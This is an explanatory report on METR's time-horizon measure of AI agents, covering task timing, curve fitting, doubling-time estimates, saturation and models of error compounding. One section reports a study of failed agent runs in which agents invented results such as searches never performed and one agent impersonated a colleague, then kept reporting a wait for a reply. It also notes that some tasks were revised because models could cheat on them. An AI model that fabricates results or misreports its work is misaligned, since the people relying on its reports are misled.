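# Will AI Agents Keep Handling Longer Tasks, and How Should Planners Act While the Trend Is Uncertain?

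## What does it mean to say that an AI agent can handle a longer task?

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, an agent fixing a bug may read the code, run it, change a line and run it again, until the bug is gone or the agent stops trying. Early models could do only work that takes a person seconds or minutes, but newer ones complete some work that takes a skilled person many hours. Anyone who plans around AI, such as a company choosing software or a government drafting rules, has to decide how much to rely on this trend continuing.

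The most widely used measure of a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. This measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR has since applied it to newer models and harder tasks. In the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the longest horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

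### Human task time as a scale of difficulty

Most tests of AI models are sets of problems scored by the share a model solves. Models fail nearly all the problems at first, but eventually every good model solves nearly all of them, and their scores are too similar to show which is better. Researchers call this saturation. Comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 one then means comparing scores on different tests and arguing about how much harder the second test was. Measuring each task by how long it takes a person puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

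The 170 tasks in the original suite take people from one second to 30 hours, and most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run) from a list of four files. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of the tool's functions.

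Two tasks that take the same time can require very different amounts of rare knowledge, which limits time as a measure of difficulty. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the interviewer, Filan, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, replied that the measure sets expertise aside on purpose. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that almost no one can, he said, yet they still struggled with tasks not much harder than booking a flight, and a scale based on how few people can do something would not capture that gap. He also suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that the time a task takes people with the relevant expertise more closely reflects the number of actions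 it requires.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR begins by timing people. For the longer tasks, it hired professional contractors with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions as the agents, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. For the shortest tasks, it timed its own staff. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. A few attempts are very slow, and the geometric mean keeps them from dominating. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time.

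Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early, and a person who quits out of boredom reveals little about the task. But dropping them probably makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are. The LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to account for failures, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

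METR then turns the model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. In the original study, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or fail. If a task has a sliding score, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. The pass mark for the eight-hour machine-learning research tasks is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

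The result is a table of task lengths and success rates, through which METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, t is the human task time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same units as t. The slope, β, governs how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so the difference log₂ h − log₂ t counts how many doublings separate the task from the horizon. When t equals h the difference is zero and p is exactly one half, whatever the slope. (Using natural logarithms instead changes the value of β and nothing else.)

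For each agent, the fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the agent's record of passes and fails most probable. Each task in a group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty versions of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

The 50% horizon is h. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.386/β), where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. Both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully separate measurements. METR (2026) describes a strange consequence of this in a post on its modelling choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. The easy failures had made the fitted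 curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

### A worked example: GPT-5 in 2025

In 2025, METR originally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the 50% horizon at 214 minutes using a larger task suite, and later models have gone well past both 50% estimates.

The two horizons are log₂(137/25), or about 2.45 doublings, apart. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives a β of about 0.565. An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so the formula becomes p = 1/(1 + exp(0.565 × 1.81)), or about 26%. The same sum for other lengths gives:

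| Human task time | Predicted success rate, GPT-5 (original 2025 figures) |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 137 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at any particular length. Each time task length doubles, the ratio of successes to failures falls by about 43%. This gradual decline is why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% one.

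The table's figures are less precise than they look. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes, and the interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, according to a LessWrong thread by tdko. Using the revised horizon of 214 minutes in the formula, with the slope unchanged, raises the eight-hour prediction from 26% to 34%. The curve also rested on little evidence for long tasks, since only 14 of the 170 original tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had human times for only six of those.

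A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of completing any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that needs one kind of two-hour job done may therefore find that an agent with a two-hour horizon nearly always succeeds or never does.

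### Common misreadings

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that people often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complex. Even careful people sometimes describe the horizon loosely. *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, at one point describes the horizon as based on the longest task a model can complete, though it then explains the curve-fitting correctly. A model's longest success is usually well beyond its horizon. For example, OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of around 110 minutes in the original study, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours.

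METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate. This is different from how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time. Running unattended all night also does not show that an agent has an overnight horizon, because a person might finish the same task in a few hours.

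The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. METR's contractors started each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows it would be much quicker. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a handful of real repairs to METR's own code and found that the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One repair required adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, while three models of the time failed to do it in about thirty attempts between them. Overall, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and not the maintainers'. If those ratios held elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work. The sample is far too small to settle the ratio, but for work that depends on knowing a codebase, it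 is hard to doubt that the horizon would be shorter if measured in a maintainer's time.

An eight-hour horizon also does not measure the share of jobs that agents can do. The suite covers a narrow range of work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. Horizons also differ between fields. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating it than for software tasks, and estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, which the suite is too small to measure. Doubling the horizon does not necessarily halve the human work that remains, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated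 ways that take longer to fix.

A large job made of many short, independent tasks does not count as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems add up to a thousand hours of human work, but METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of the agent, could each take one problem without knowing what the others had done. With GPT-5's original figures, an agent would solve around 660 of them, and each failure would leave the other answers unaffected. For a single thousand-hour task, the same formula predicts a chance of success under 1%, though an extrapolation that far beyond the data may be unreliable. The tasks METR has in mind cannot be split up in this way. Its standard example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A firm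 that wants a million invoices sorted does not need an agent with a long horizon, because each invoice is a short task.

### Doubling time

The doubling time is how long the longest time horizon among available models takes to double. If it is d months, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months, roughly what Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.6 months means about ten times. A horizon of 137 minutes would grow in a year to about seven and a half hours at the slower rate and about 23 hours at the faster rate.

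A mistake in the doubling time shifts a forecast far more than a mistake in the horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, models would reach a month of human work (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later, or one doubling time, if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

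## How fast has the time horizon grown, and how firmly is the rate known?

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR used more tasks and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

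Even the slowest of these rates is fast, but a planner would prepare very differently for 3.3-fold growth in a year than for the 17-fold growth that an 89-day doubling time implies. The estimates differ partly because progress probably sped up over this period. They also differ because METR changed its tasks, the estimated rate depends on the starting year, and the newest models pass too many of the suite's tasks for METR to measure them precisely.

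### The effect of the start date and the tasks

METR calculates the doubling time by plotting each record-setting model's time horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fitting a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision, changed the time horizon estimates by changing the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimated lengths for the rest.

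METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The revised trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for those three with new ones for later models.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6× a year) | 196 days (3.6× a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6× a year) | 131 days (6.9× a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10× a year) | 89 days (17× a year) |

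(METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.)

A later start date gives a faster rate on both suites, so the new tasks cannot be the only reason for the apparent speed-up, though they do make it look larger. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an earlier model, fell by 57% and 35%, while those for the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepted this small change in what it was measuring to get a better suite.

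The uncertainty in these rates is large. For models released since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one. The overlap doesn't show that the difference between the two rates is due to chance. METR points out that the intervals describe how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, while these two suites share most of their tasks. METR gave no interval for the rates since 2024, which are based on fewer models and so must be less certain.

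In August 2025, before METR revised its suite, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already noticed faster growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He read this as progress "probably somewhat faster than the historical rate", but not much faster, and without any very large jumps. His calculation used METR's data, so it is not independent evidence. Splitting a noisy record where it seems to bend is also risky, because a run of good results will look like a new trend if the measurement starts there.

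The November 2026 doubling time of about 110 days falls between the 131 and 89 days of Time Horizon 1.1. It suggests that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 has continued, but by itself it is not a sign of further acceleration. At the start of the year, no one could have said with confidence that the faster growth would continue.

### Saturation

To estimate a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

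METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the test had many shorter tasks to establish that the model was at least fairly good, but very few long ones to establish an upper limit. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days, so METR could not tell whether Opus 4.6 was roughly on the old trend or more than a year ahead of it.

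A single task could move the estimate a long way. METR's Joel Becker, interviewed by Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, said that adding or removing one task might have changed the result from around 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. (METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and its estimate is now about 12 hours.)

Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of sets of repeated attempts at one task, the attempts all passed or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks.

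Wide uncertainty intervals make it hard to judge the size of any one advance. Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months later with more than twice that. The point estimates imply a doubling time of just over two months, but the intervals overlap, with the one for Opus 4.5 reaching up to 12.2 hours and the one for Opus 4.6 reaching down to 5.3 hours. Since both models faced the same tasks, the newer model's better results are good evidence that it is more capable, but weak evidence of how much more. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months could be a statistical artefact.

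In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Adding longer tasks could help, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs to do it.

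It is also unclear what a time horizon of several hundred hours would mean, because longer tasks may test something different. Cotra points out that nobody could usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on everything learned so far. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that would take one person years nearly always can and should be divided. If most very long projects are collections of weeks-long jobs, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time.

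The November 2026 update used new and harder tasks, still with answers that could be checked. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR tested. (METR also tested models on work that requires human judgment to score, which a later section covers.)

Comparing the headline numbers directly is misleading because the tasks changed. The longest horizon rose from about 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November. That is 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or one every seven or eight months, as if growth had fallen back to its old rate. But if the true February figure, for Opus 4.6, was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 3.8 months. Errors in the estimates matter less over a longer period. METR rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour in early 2025, and growth from one hour to 27 in roughly 20 months means a doubling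 every 4.2 months. This calculation is crude and compares different tasks, but it gives some independent support to a doubling time of around four months.

### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times it is based on. METR treats each task's length as known, although some lengths come from a few attempts and others are estimates. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler redid the analysis treating the lengths as uncertain, which made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error in the lengths as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

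The doubling time is more stable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is 2.3 times as long too. The line on the chart moves up, but its slope stays the same. At the November rate, this error shifts a forecast by only about four months.

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler identified one possible bias of this kind but could not test for it without more data from METR. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

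Errors in the estimated task lengths could make growth look faster or slower than it was. On the new suite, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings. If the estimates for long tasks were too high and Opus 4.5's true horizon was half as long, there would have been only 5.5 doublings in the same period, and each would have taken about 18% longer. A four-month doubling time would then become about 4.7 months, which is enough to matter but well short of seven months.

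### Tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. One of their two versions also used item-response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of each question together.

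The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

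Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by dividing the 79 groups of related tasks into five sets and predicting the results on each set from a curve fitted to the other four. Both versions of their curve scored better than a standard logistic fit on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

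This has little effect on the current growth rate, since the leading models passed the 30-minute mark long ago. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth. The version that used item-response theory also gives each model an ability score, which is estimated partly from human times but not expressed in hours. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. The steady climb therefore seems to reflect how models perform across the whole suite, even if the hours on the axis are less exact than they look.

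The flat stretch matters more for the future. METR's original tasks end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty is flat again between, say, 40 and 400 hours, a modest improvement in the models could increase horizons tenfold. Horizons could instead stall while the models kept improving if difficulty rises steeply over that range.

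### Why several curves fit the same record

All of these doubling times describe an exponential curve, in which the horizon grows by the same percentage each month. Growth could instead follow at least three other patterns. In linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes each month. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped curve starts like an exponential, then levels off at a ceiling.

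All four curves look similar over a short enough period, because any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. They separate only after many doublings. Lee puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds, so the rise to 27 hours is more than 15 doublings, which is more than enough to rule out linear growth. METR compared an exponential curve with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than an exponential and reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better than either for models released up to March 2025.

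A mild acceleration is harder to detect. Suppose the next doubling takes 110 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Four doublings would then take 378 days, rather than the 440 they would take at a constant rate. That two-month difference is small when a single model's uncertainty interval can cover more than a year of progress. But if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years, so it must break down before then.

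The drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as the start date moves later could be part of such an acceleration. It could equally come from a single change of pace around 2024, followed by steady growth. The November estimate fits a single change slightly better because it is not shorter than 89 days, but this is a weak test because the tasks changed.

An S-curve is the hardest to rule out. The standard form is

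h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where h is now the longest horizon at date t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling. While h is far below K, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the formula is almost exactly exponential. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − h/K), so a model at a tenth of the ceiling is still improving at 90% of the initial rate.

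For example, suppose that the horizon is 27 hours, that the initial doubling time was 110 days and that there is a ceiling at 270 hours. The doubling time would by now have lengthened only to 122 days. With a ceiling at 108 hours it would be 147 days. METR's interval for models since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, so neither slowdown would stand out from the noise. The forecasts, however, would soon be very different:

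| | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 270 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| After one year | about 270 hours | about 140 hours |
| After two years | about 2,700 hours | about 250 hours |

METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. It says that with data from only the left-hand side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, and a planner who reads METR's straight line as a finding that growth will continue has misunderstood it.

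An S-curve can be tested if growth has already passed its midpoint, because the ceiling on this curve is exactly twice the horizon at the midpoint. If the midpoint had come by the end of 2025, when the leading estimate was 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, the ceiling would be at most 10.7 hours, or about 24 hours using the top of that model's interval, 12.2 hours. The 27 hours reported in November 2026 is above both limits. METR measured it on different tasks, so it does not decisively rule out the higher limit, but an S-curve that had passed its midpoint by the end of 2025 now looks like a poor fit to the record. An S-curve with a ceiling in the hundreds of hours still fits as well as it did before.

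*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results, reached a similar conclusion through a more formal comparison of four statistical models of the trend. All four fitted the data about equally well and gave nearly the same picture of the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Measuring existing AI models more precisely is unlikely to change this. The curves will separate as newer AI models arrive, or people can choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the computing power and money behind the growth can keep increasing.

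### No scale with equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to describing AI progress as exponential at all. Measuring how fast something grows requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount, and he argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Scoring six out of ten on a mathematics test suggests more mathematical ability than scoring four, but it does not mean 50% more. Test scores, he says, rank people or models but do not measure the distances between them.

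Lewis compares two popular charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one number, has risen in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon has risen faster and faster. He argues that they show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, because the horizon grows roughly exponentially with the total score on METR's suite. On that view, steady gains in score appear as exponential gains in hours, probably because of how the time people need for a task increases with its difficulty.

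Treating hours as equal units of capability also gives the odd result that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released a few months apart, was larger than all previous progress in AI combined. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6 added nearly seven hours to it.

Lewis thinks the ECI does not solve the problem, because its units depend on an assumed mathematical relationship between ability and test scores, and other assumptions can fit the scores just as well. He adds that researchers design and choose tests to tell current models apart, so changes in the tests can look like changes in the models. He suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could explain why both the ECI and the time horizon show a speed-up in 2024.

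His argument is strongest against claims such as "AI is now twice as capable". It is weaker against the time horizon taken literally, because a two-hour task does take a person twice as long as a one-hour task. A company that wants to know whether agents will soon handle day-long tasks can use the time horizon without deciding how much more capable the agents have become. But it cannot infer from a steady doubling time that each doubling required the same improvement in the models, or that the next one will be as easy as the last.

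## How do small gains in reliability become large gains in task length?

A steady doubling in task length may require only small improvements in a model. If a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it, an agent that makes mistakes half as often can complete a chain twice as long.

### Chains of steps

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent and that any error is fatal. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length of chain that the agent completes half the time:

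n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of single steps right can handle a chain of steps ten times as long as one that gets 99% right, though their scores on a single-step test look almost the same. Starting at 99%, an agent needs half a percentage point of extra accuracy to double the length it can handle, a quarter of a point to double it again, and an eighth for the third doubling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

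This makes continued growth more plausible, but it doesn't explain why growth would continue. On this model, the horizon can keep doubling every 3.6 months only if the error rate keeps halving every 3.6 months. Each halving adds less to reliability than the one before, but it may be much harder to achieve if the easy errors are gone.

A well-known argument that long tasks would stay out of reach makes the same assumptions. In a March 2023 debate at New York University, the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which Sinha and colleagues cite. An autoregressive model writes one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on what came before. If each addition might be wrong, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. At a 1% error rate per step, an agent would complete a 1,000-step task about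 once in 23,000 attempts.

LeCun's arithmetic is correct for any fixed error rate, but error rates have not stayed fixed. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same agent would complete the task more than a third of the time. His argument shows that some tasks will be too long for any agent that makes fatal errors at a constant rate, but not whether that limit is an hour or a year.

### Agents that repair their errors

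Both arguments assume that every error is fatal, which is plainly false of a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault. Suppose the agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors before they do lasting damage. If errors are rare, the number of steps it completes half the time is roughly:

n ≈ 0.693 / (e × (1 − r))

An agent that has a 1% error rate and repairs 90% of its errors can go about 693 steps, as far as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Raising the repair rate to 95% doubles that distance, even if the agent makes as many errors as before.

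Agents can repair their mistakes, so a run with many errors can still succeed. This greatly weakens the argument that compounding errors make long tasks infeasible. It also complicates the argument that small gains in reliability let agents handle much longer tasks, because better accuracy on single steps adds length only if it removes errors that the agent would have failed to repair. An agent that stops making typing errors, which the computer would have reported anyway, works faster but gains little ability to take on longer tasks.

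The formula also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which every step was easy. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out a step wrongly.

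The researchers first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of different sizes and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

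Accuracy fell during the run partly because the models' earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. The researchers showed this by replacing the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in them, and telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not affected by the errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

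Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. Among 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors came at a constant rate, Claude's accuracy per step would be about 99.95% and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would let GPT-5 add five times as many numbers.

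The experiment shows that tiny differences in reliability per step can have large effects, but adding numbers is very different from running a project. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their scoring also counted any mistake as a failure, so we learn little from it about correcting mistakes.

### Where errors enter long runs

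In real work, an agent often finds evidence that it has made a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and record where the error that caused the failure began, whether anything contradicted it, and what the agents did next.

The errors began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The most common kind, in 42% of runs, was a bad decision by an agent that had the information to make a better one. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error usually came early but its symptoms appeared much later.

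In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. Agents tried to respond to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents got stuck again.

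A single early error can waste the rest of a run. In a simulated software company, an agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Going back to an earlier saved state would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop was already wrong, so the agents would have repeated the failure. This suggests that longer runs will require agents to make fewer slips and also to notice contradictions and change their plans.

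The study can't be used to estimate how often agents repair their errors, because it left out successful runs, where most of the repairs would be. No person checked a sample of Claude's labels, though in 59% of the runs that people had already labelled, Claude placed the error within one step of where they had. Most of the runs were also short, with a median of nine steps in one group and 33 in another.

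### The half-life model

METR's results offer another way to check whether long tasks behave like chains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, divided tasks into minutes of human task time instead of steps. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, so that its success rate decays in the same way as a radioactive material:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

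Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and taking base-2 logarithms gives an 80% horizon of t = −h × log₂ 0.8, or 0.32h. The same calculation for 99% gives 0.0145h, or about h/69. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, an agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon, or roughly 22 months later at one doubling every 3.6 months.

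This model predicts that an AI's 80% horizon will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, but the ratios in METR's published figures are lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord thought close enough to 0.32 given the noise. The ratio was 0.18 in GPT-5's original figures and only 0.07 in the first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which were 63 minutes and 14.5 hours. METR reads both horizons off its fitted logistic curve, so the ratios partly reflect the curve's shape, but the gap is now too large to ignore.

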